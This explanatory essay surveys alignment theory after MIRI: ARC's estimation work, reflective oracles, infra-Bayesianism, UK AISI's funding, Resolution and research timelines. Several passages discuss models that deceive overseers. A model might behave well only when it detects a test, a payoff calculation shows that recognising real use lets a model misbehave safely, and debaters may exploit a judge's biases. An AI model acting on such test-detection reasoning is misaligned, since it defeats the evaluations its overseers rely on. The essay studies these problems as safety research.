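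The models' forecasts improved quickly over the first 5,000 to 10,000 tokens and then levelled off. Balcells and colleagues used linear regression to read the ideal beliefs from the models' internal states, with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99. They then altered the part of the internal state that the regression had identified. Forecasts stayed about as good when the altered part encoded a suitable belief, and became much worse when it encoded an unrelated one. This suggests that the models use the beliefs, which the regression alone could not show.

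The models' forecasts were less impressive than their internal states. The main model, Qwen3.5-9B, was typically about as accurate as a simple predictor that uses only the last three to five tokens. On many of the processes in two of the four families, the smallest model did no better than a predictor that uses only the last token. Forecasts that the researchers read directly from the middle layers were usually better than the model's own output, so the models seem to contain useful information that their output does not fully reflect.

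Balcells and colleagues chose processes that the models could already predict well, so the results do not show how often belief states appear when prediction is difficult. A larger obstacle to applying the method is that the researchers knew the hidden process and could calculate the right answer. Nobody has a list of the hidden states for an ordinary conversation, so either the theory would have to provide a way to discover them or researchers would have to guess which beliefs to look for.

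A related study, *Beliefs in feedback* (2026), trained transformers on processes that influence one another, a setting closer to that of agents. The networks represented their beliefs about each process separately, and the researchers could change one belief without changing the others. If this holds for richer systems, it might be possible to find what a network believes about a particular agent in its surroundings.

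### The matching sampling principle

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), founded by Paul Christiano, wants to predict a network's behaviour from its parameters, without observing it. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by an ARC researcher, explains how this might make AI safer. Suppose a model would cause a catastrophe on one input in a billion. Testing a million inputs would probably miss the problem, and a deceptive model might behave well whenever it detected a test. ARC hopes to calculate how often the model would misbehave, then train it until that rate is acceptably low.

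ARC's matching sampling principle is the conjecture that, for any network architecture and any desired accuracy, there is a "mechanistic" method of estimating average behaviour that does at least as well as sampling. The average-case form of the conjecture requires the method to work on average over networks with random parameters.

A single artificial neuron shows the difference. Suppose it multiplies two inputs by 3 and 4, adds the results and outputs the total if it is positive, or zero otherwise. If the inputs are independent and follow a standard bell curve, the total follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5, so the neuron's average output is 5/√(2π), or about 1.99. Estimating that average from 100 random pairs of inputs would typically give an error of about 0.3.

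Later layers are harder because their inputs are no longer independent or normally distributed. ARC's method estimates each layer's cumulants from those of the layer before. Cumulants are summary statistics, and the first two are the mean and variance. ARC reports that, for simple multilayer networks with random parameters, this method takes less computation than sampling to reach the same accuracy.

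ARC has no exact definition of "mechanistic". Its working rule is never to assume that unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour. The account's example is whether more of the integers up to 2<sup>30</sup> have an even or an odd number of prime factors. Each integer scores +1 if that number is even and −1 if it is odd, and the task is to estimate the average score.

Suppose someone checks 1,000 numbers and finds 520 even cases and 480 odd ones, for a total of +40. Sampling gives an estimate of 40/1,000, or 0.04, on the assumption that the other billion numbers are similar. The mechanistic estimate starts from the presumption that the scores balance and are unrelated to one another. Under that presumption, the 1,000 known scores change the total by 40 and give no information about the rest, so the estimate is 40/2<sup>30</sup>, or about 0.00000004. If the presumption is wrong, ARC believes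 there must be a reason that someone could discover and add to the estimate.

An explanation of a network would have to supply such reasons. Training creates structure that random parameters lack, so an estimate that works for random networks can fail badly for a trained one. ARC wants to record this structure as training creates it, and use it as advice to correct the estimate. The structure might be impossible to find after training, because cryptographers believe that anyone can scramble a program so thoroughly that nobody can learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs.

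This is a form of logical uncertainty. A network's parameters determine its average output, but calculating that average exactly takes too long. ARC's account defines its probabilities as the best guesses of a clever gambler with limited computing power, and uses the trillionth digit of pi as an example. ARC traces the principle to its earlier research on heuristic estimation, so the connection to logical induction is that both address the same question. Logical induction covers every mathematical statement but sets no useful time limit. ARC estimates one quantity at a time and compares the estimate with that of a standard method given the same computing time.

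That comparison lets researchers work on the principle without first accepting ARC's views on AI. An expert on another kind of network or program can try to beat sampling there and will know whether they have succeeded. The rest of the plan is much less developed. According to the account, ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial example of turning structure into advice, and has spent little time on how to handle real data or how to define good behaviour. Until ARC can find and use the structure in trained networks, its successes will be limited to networks that nobody would deploy.

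### Reflective oracles and the grain of truth

MIRI's own work on agents that predict one another began with a problem from game theory. A player who updates beliefs by the rules of probability can learn an opponent's strategy if those beliefs initially gave that strategy some chance. Game theorists call this condition a grain of truth, and it is hard to meet when both players are learning. Suppose each player considers every strategy that a class of programs can carry out. Finding the best reply means averaging over all those programs, which usually takes more computing power than any one of them uses. The player's own strategy is then outside the class, so an opponent who reasons in the same way has never considered it.

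A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that avoids this problem. A program can ask it whether another program will output 1 with probability above q, even if the other program also consults the oracle. The oracle answers yes if the probability is above q and no if it is below, and it may answer at random if the probability is exactly q.

The random answers prevent contradictions. Consider a program that queries the oracle about whether the program will output 1 with a probability above 50%, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would always output 0, and if it always answered no, the program would always output 1, so the oracle would be wrong in both cases. If the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with a probability of exactly 50%, and either answer is allowed.

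The same device connects prediction to the Nash equilibrium of game theory, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. Suppose each player asks the oracle whether the other is more likely to play heads and then makes the best reply. If the second player favoured heads, the first would always play heads, so the second would switch to tails. Favouring tails leads to a similar contradiction. The only consistent outcome is for both to play heads half the time, which is the game's Nash equilibrium.

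MIRI developed this approach in 2015 and 2016, in papers that included "A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem", which Soares had expected outside reviewers to like best. Game theorists could recognise both the problem and the equilibrium. But no computer can implement a reflective oracle, and the theory makes no prediction that researchers could check by examining a trained network. They would have to replace the oracle with an approximation and find out how much of the result still holds.

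The subject has since moved closer to machine learning. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (November 2025) presents its theory as a framework for multi-agent learning, in which several learners adapt to one another. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (2026) cites that paper alongside standard work on reinforcement learning. The citation is a small sign of uptake, but it brings embedded agents into a literature where MIRI's papers rarely appeared.

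### Kosoy's learning-theoretic programme

Vanessa Kosoy's programme has the closest ties to MIRI of any current work that uses learning theory. Kosoy began by reading papers on general AI by Hutter and others, then wrote about the subject online until MIRI offered to pay for the research. Kosoy explained in an interview with Will Petillo that the learning-theoretic programme starts from AIXI and classical reinforcement learning and aims to identify what they lack as a theory of agents.

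They lack a satisfactory way to learn about a world too complicated to model. Guarantees for Bayesian learners usually assume that one of the learner's hypotheses is true, which an agent smaller than its world can't count on. Kosoy's answer, infra-Bayesianism, lets a hypothesis describe some features of the world and leave others open. Such a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, and the agent chooses the strategy with the best expected result under the least favourable distribution in the set.

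Suppose an agent can bet on each of 100 coin tosses, winning or losing one point, or can decline to bet. It knows that every even-numbered toss lands heads but has no idea what determines the others. An ordinary Bayesian would have to assign probabilities to the odd-numbered tosses anyway. The infra-Bayesian hypothesis contains every distribution in which the even-numbered tosses land heads. By betting on heads for those and declining the rest, the agent is certain to score 50 points. No strategy can guarantee a higher expected score, because any bet on an odd-numbered toss has an expected gain of zero or less under some distribution in the set.

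The example shows the kind of guarantee the programme is meant to produce, but it involves no learning because the agent starts with the right hypothesis. A learner would have to find that hypothesis among many and limit its losses in the meantime. Learning theorists would recognise this as a question about regret, the measure they already use for online learning. They may find the rest of the programme harder to relate to their field. It includes infra-Bayesian physicalism, metacognitive agents and the goal of a definition of agency that covers machines, people and possible aliens.

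Kosoy wants this generality for practical reasons. For an AI system to learn what people value, the theory has to describe people as agents too. Kosoy also doubts that systems trained to imitate people will stay aligned when they have to plan far beyond their training data. And nobody knows which algorithms future systems will use.

Kosoy told Petillo that the programme does not focus on deep learning because nobody has a good mathematical account of why it works. Theorists can prove that in some situations one neural network cannot feasibly learn to imitate another, yet networks succeed on many real problems. Presumably those problems share some property that makes them learnable, but theorists have identified it only in simple cases, such as networks with two or three layers. Kosoy hopes to bring deep learning into the theory once someone finds that property.

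## Partnerships between theorists and machine-learning researchers

Most of the theorems about agents that reached machine-learning conferences came from people who already worked alongside machine-learning researchers. MIRI's staff worked apart from the field, so they needed partners. Theorists have since tried partnerships ranging from a single paper with an outside specialist to a new organisation with a $160 million grant.

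### Papers with outside specialists

The cheapest arrangement was to write a paper with someone who knew the relevant field. For the HOL paper, Benya Fallenstein contributed the question of how a program can trust its successor, and Ramana Kumar of the University of Cambridge contributed expertise in the proof assistant. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that funds work on AI risk, supported Kumar's research on the subject with a grant of less than $40,000.

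Jan Leike played a similar role in "A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem". He had studied AIXI-like learners as a doctoral student under Marcus Hutter, while his co-authors Fallenstein and Jessica Taylor had worked on reflective oracles.

Both papers appeared at suitable conferences, but neither led to a lasting joint programme. Kumar joined DeepMind, where he helped write the 2022 paper on goal misgeneralization and another on how to identify agents in a causal model. Leike worked at DeepMind and OpenAI before moving to Anthropic, and concentrated on training AI systems with human feedback. Both continued to work on alignment, but mostly with trained networks.

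### University groups

Stuart Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2016. Open Philanthropy gave about $5.5 million over five years to launch it, eleven times its grant to MIRI that year. Russell had co-written the standard textbook on AI, so students could work on alignment under him with less risk to their reputations. The university also gave them a route to academic jobs. MIRI's circle had already posed some of the alignment problems. Andrew Critch, who had co-written "Logical Induction" and MIRI's machine-learning agenda, moved from MIRI to the centre.

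The centre's researchers developed the off-switch game and studied machines that learn what people want. Its former students may matter as much as its papers. Dylan Hadfield-Menell became a professor at MIT, Rohin Shah went to DeepMind, and Adam Gleave co-founded FAR.AI, a nonprofit that does safety research and runs workshops for the field.

The centre took up the parts of MIRI's agenda about human values and correction, but did little work on logical uncertainty or the trust between an agent and its successors. Doctoral students have about five years to publish several papers, so they have reason to choose problems they can state in an existing framework, such as the off-switch game.

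Vincent Conitzer, who worked with Abram Demski on bounded rationality, leads a group at Carnegie Mellon University that studies games between AI systems. At a FAR.AI workshop in March 2026, he proposed designing better safety tests using the theory of imperfect recall, which covers players who can't tell which point in a game they have reached. *London Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026) summarises his aim as making tests indistinguishable from real use.

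A calculation shows why this would help. Suppose a model gains 1 by misbehaving in real use and loses 5 by misbehaving in a test. If it can't tell them apart, misbehaving loses more than it gains on average once more than one in six situations are tests. If it can recognise real use, it can misbehave only then, however many tests there are. Designers can learn from the theory what a test has to achieve, but machine-learning researchers still have to build one that a capable model can't recognise.

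### Theorists inside AI companies

Theorists have worked at DeepMind from the start. Its co-founder Shane Legg wrote his doctoral thesis under Hutter, and the company later hired Hutter and another of his students, Tom Everitt. The company pays their salaries and gives them colleagues who train networks every day. DeepMind researchers proved the theorem that general agents must learn world models, and in the same paper they tested their procedure for extracting those models on trained agents.

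Companies also influence what their theorists work on. Several alignment researchers founded Resolution, a nonprofit, in June 2026. They stayed outside the companies because they believe that safety research there has narrowed to a few mostly empirical approaches, and that theorists who join find it hard to resist more urgent work. They also want to be free to raise the alarm if they find only obstacles. Leike's departure from OpenAI in 2024 somewhat supports their concern about independence. He had led its main alignment team with Ilya Sutskever, and said publicly that safety had taken second place to products.

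Shah, who had earlier argued that MIRI's theories were too far from real systems, told the London workshop what companies need from theorists. According to *London Alignment Workshop 2026*, he thought theory was most useful when it dealt with topics practitioners care about, made testable predictions and offered concrete solutions. He also wanted theorists to consider computing costs and how hard a method is to implement.

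Logical induction does badly by Shah's standards because it takes too much computation to run in practice and makes no predictions about a particular network. The research on belief states in transformers does better because it predicted a pattern that anyone could look for. But the same standards would have ruled out much early work on corrigibility, which dealt with a problem that few practitioners cared about at the time.

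### MIRI's former researchers

When the members of MIRI's Agent Foundations team left in June 2024, they did not move to a new institution together. Supporters set up the Agent Foundations Field Network (AFFINE) and applied for funding for several of them, but AFFINE received relatively little, and the researchers mostly had to apply for grants individually. Some people in the field thought this suited the researchers, because they had different ideas about what to pursue. Others thought the researchers badly needed an institution that could handle administration and attract larger grants.

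Demski continued as an independent researcher, studying when one agent can trust another. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a former MIRI researcher and co-author of logical induction, left the field and founded the Berkeley Genomics Project, which promotes reproductive genomics, in the hope that more intelligent people would be better able to deal with AI. Nate Soares stayed at MIRI and now mainly warns the public and governments about the danger from AI. The researchers with the most experience of agent foundations therefore dispersed just as much more money became available for theory.

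### The ILIAD conferences

Theorists began meeting regularly in Berkeley two months after the team left MIRI. About 120 people attended the first ILIAD conference there in August and September 2024, according to ILIAD (2025). The organisers had announced Scott Garrabrant, Vanessa Kosoy, John Wentworth, Everitt and the physicist James Crutchfield as speakers. Crutchfield is a pioneer of computational mechanics, the theory behind the research on belief states. The organisers left most of the programme open for participants to lead their own sessions.

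The organisers wanted to connect academia with the Alignment Forum, where much of the theory appears. They reported that some academics find alignment research sloppy and ignorant of earlier work, while some alignment researchers find academia slow and unwilling to face hard problems, and they thought both criticisms had some merit.

The organisers also found it hard to run a peer-reviewed publication. The first proceedings contained nine workshop papers and took more than eight months, longer than a typical machine-learning conference takes. The organisers randomly assigned two reviews to each person who submitted a paper, so people often reviewed work outside their expertise.

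For the second issue, ILIAD planned to finish reviews within two months and pay about $200 for each useful review. It also planned to print a second abstract, written by a reviewer, giving the summary they wished they had read before starting the paper. Such an abstract might have helped the experts who reviewed MIRI's papers in 2016, who had to work out for themselves why anyone would want the results.

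The organisers generally turn away papers that an existing journal could review well, including most research on the inner workings of neural networks. This provides a venue for theory that has no suitable journal, but it also separates that theory from the papers that machine-learning researchers read. A planned journal for alignment research may have the same difficulty, because *An Alignment Journal* gives its initial focus as conceptual and theoretical work. Its founders argue in a further account that workshop papers do little for careers and that forum posts rarely get deep expert review unless they are very popular.

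The third ILIAD conference was planned for 3–7 August 2026, with 150 to 200 people. By then Iliad had become an umbrella organisation for applied mathematics in alignment. In *Announcing* (2026), Iliad offered a three-week introductory course that August, with $5,000 towards travel and housing, and said it would choose applicants by their estimated mathematical strength. Iliad also pays for mentored research fellowships of 11 to 14 weeks, whereas newcomers to MIRI's research had often needed savings to reach that stage.

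### Public money for theory

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 to try to attract academics with grants. The project had £15 million from governments, companies and charities. *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, published by Transformer, put Open Philanthropy's spending on technical alignment and oversight the year before at a smaller sum, around $12 million. The UK government offered grants of up to £1 million and a share of up to £5 million in cloud computing credits.

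Geoffrey Irving, then the institute's chief scientist, advertised the fund and an accompanying conference to users of Lean, a proof assistant. Irving (2025) explained in *UK AI Security Institute Alignment Conference* that the aim was to bring more experts in complexity theory, learning dynamics and other areas of theory into safety, including people who had never worked on it. The first person to reply asked, "Why complexity theory?"

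In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed debate, a method in which two AI systems argue over a question and a less capable judge picks the winner. In the idealised theory, a judge limited to polynomial computation can settle any question in the class PSPACE if both debaters play perfectly. PSPACE contains every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, and most theorists believe that many of these problems are far too hard for the judge alone.

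However, a dishonest debater can spread an error across so many steps that an honest opponent cannot find it. In a newer version called prover-estimator debate, one system breaks a claim into smaller claims and the other estimates the probability of each. The size of the circuit the estimator needs depends on factors such as the number of levels in the argument, the number of smaller claims at each step and the permitted error. In one open problem, UK AISI asks theorists to remove one of these factors from the bound on circuit size or show that the bound cannot be improved.

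A complexity theorist can recognise a solution to this problem without having an opinion about AI risk, as the reviewer of the HOL paper could. Whether the solution would make AI safer depends on how closely trained debaters resemble ideal ones. Experiments presented in London gave mixed evidence. Rory Greig of Google DeepMind showed that debate can make it harder for a model to exploit an AI judge during training. Konstantinos Voudouris of UK AISI found that debate can backfire when debaters exploit a judge's consistent biases.

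UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions and chose 60 projects. New partners raised the fund to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, for an average of £450,000 per project. The fund offered money, specific questions and advice from the institute's researchers, which is much of what interested researchers in Vael Gates's interviews had said they needed.

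One grant went to the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and their colleagues, who study how rules and information affect people's incentives. They plan to examine what changes when designers can make one party forget, which is possible with an AI system but not with a person. Another went to Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford, who are testing an optimisation procedure designed to reach solutions with known probabilities. If it works on large networks, researchers could better predict which of several solutions training will find.

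Brooks (2026) reported in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* that the Canadian research organisation CIFAR funded four more projects in February 2026, giving each $165,000 for one year. The projects draw on fields such as game theory, statistics and physics, and have until 2027 to produce results.

UK AISI had promised another round of applications for the summer of 2026. By August, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* said that the call was closed and that a similar programme was unlikely that year. It gave no reason, but by then Irving and other members of the team behind the fund had left or were leaving to start Resolution. Academics who had begun planning research around the fund could not count on a second grant.

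### Resolution

Resolution, first called Sequent, puts theorists and engineers in the same organisation. Its founders come from UK AISI's alignment team and from Timaeus, a nonprofit that applies singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how networks learn, to alignment. They expect to employ 40 to 80 people within two years. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, welcomed the plan in *Import AI 461* (Clark, 2026) because he thought better alignment methods were needed before AI systems begin to build their successors. Anthropic is one of the companies whose approach Resolution criticises.

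Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base grant of $108 million and a further $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, confirmed the grant six weeks after its first conversation with Resolution. By contrast, it had consulted twelve advisers and reviewers before giving MIRI $500,000 in 2016. The full $160 million is more than 40 times the three-year grant MIRI received in 2017.

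Agent foundations is a small part of what Resolution hopes to cover. The founders list it under game theory, alongside mechanism design and the study of programs that can read one another's code. They think some of its ideas could improve existing methods for language models long before anyone completes the theory. They also expect results in one area to be useful in others. For instance, debate might have a safe equilibrium that training never reaches, and learning theory could show whether training will reach it.

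Resolution's founders hope for asymptotic guarantees, which are proofs that the chance of unsafe behaviour becomes tolerably low if quantities such as training time and data are large enough. They do not expect to prove that a superintelligent system is safe. Their proofs would rely on assumptions about training that real networks may not satisfy, and they would then try to bring training practice closer to those assumptions. Logical induction's guarantees were also asymptotic, but Resolution can at least measure how real systems behave as training continues.

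### Is there time for theory?

Irving told Tom Reed on the 80,000 Hours podcast on 29 June 2026 that he expects full-blown superintelligence in roughly two to three years. A timeline this short seems to favour methods that already work. MIRI's leaders reached a more drastic conclusion in 2024, when they gave up hope that alignment research would succeed in time without a halt to AI development.

When he opened the London workshop, Gleave made a different case for relying less on new theory. He argued that researchers already have useful tools, such as layered defences and methods of detecting deception, but largely fail to use them. He thought the main obstacle was the lack of a shared standard for what makes an AI system safe. Engineers build safe bridges with tested rules of thumb, and he wanted AI developers to work similarly. If he is right, a theorist might do more good over the next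 two years by helping to test and improve such rules than by developing new theory.

Resolution replies that the companies' methods are "essentially reactive" and give no principled warning of when they will fail. A model that behaves well in tests may behave differently on a long task in the real world, and its developers need some reason to expect that it won't. UK AISI also thought theory had received too little attention, and in *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* it deliberately chose research areas that it believed the safety community underrated.

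Resolution's founders also think AI systems have made theoretical research easier. They cite the rapid improvement of coding agents since late 2025 and AI's recent refutation of Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which mathematicians had tried to settle since 1946. Erdős conjectured that the maximum number of pairs exactly one unit apart among n points in a plane grows only slightly faster than n, more slowly than n<sup>1+ε</sup> for any fixed ε above zero.

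That problem was stated exactly, so mathematicians knew what would count as an answer. Much of agent foundations has yet to be formulated that precisely, and Resolution concedes that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics. Open Philanthropy's advisers had mostly doubted whether MIRI's theorems mattered, so proving them faster would not have changed their minds.

How much time AI could save depends on how much of the work it speeds up. Suppose a research programme would take six years without AI.

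| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Time needed if AI does that share 10 times faster | Time needed if AI does it instantly |
|---|---|---|
| One third | 4.2 years | 4 years |
| Two thirds | 2.4 years | 2 years |
| Nine tenths | 1.1 years | 0.6 years |

If AI helps only with proofs, and proofs are a third of the work, the programme misses Irving's deadline even if the proofs take no time. But proofs can also help researchers choose definitions by showing what follows from each one, as they did for logical induction. If AI could prove theorems quickly, a theorist could test many more definitions and discard those with poor consequences. AI would then speed up a larger share of the work, though someone would still have to judge which consequences are desirable.

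Checking the results is also difficult. Aleksandr Bowkis of UK AISI warned in London that even well-intentioned AI research agents can produce plausible but wrong work that people and other agents fail to catch. Their errors may also be correlated, so a second agent may miss the same mistake as the first. Resolution plans to have models from different families check one another's work, and to test theory and experiments against each other. A formal proof catches mistakes in reasoning, but it cannot show that the definitions describe a real AI system.

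Resolution's founders admit that no nonprofit working on alignment theory has yet changed how companies train their largest models. They are also not confident that automated research will arrive in time, and they defend their plan as a set of bets that could all fail.

Short timelines also affect whom theorists recruit. Resolution does not plan to hire people who still need substantial mentoring, and its founders worry that this could reduce opportunities for newcomers. Iliad instead added three fellowship groups in late 2026, explaining that "Timelines are short" (Iliad, 2026). Fellows who start in December will finish in March 2027, which on Irving's forecast leaves them 15 to 27 months to contribute before superintelligence arrives.
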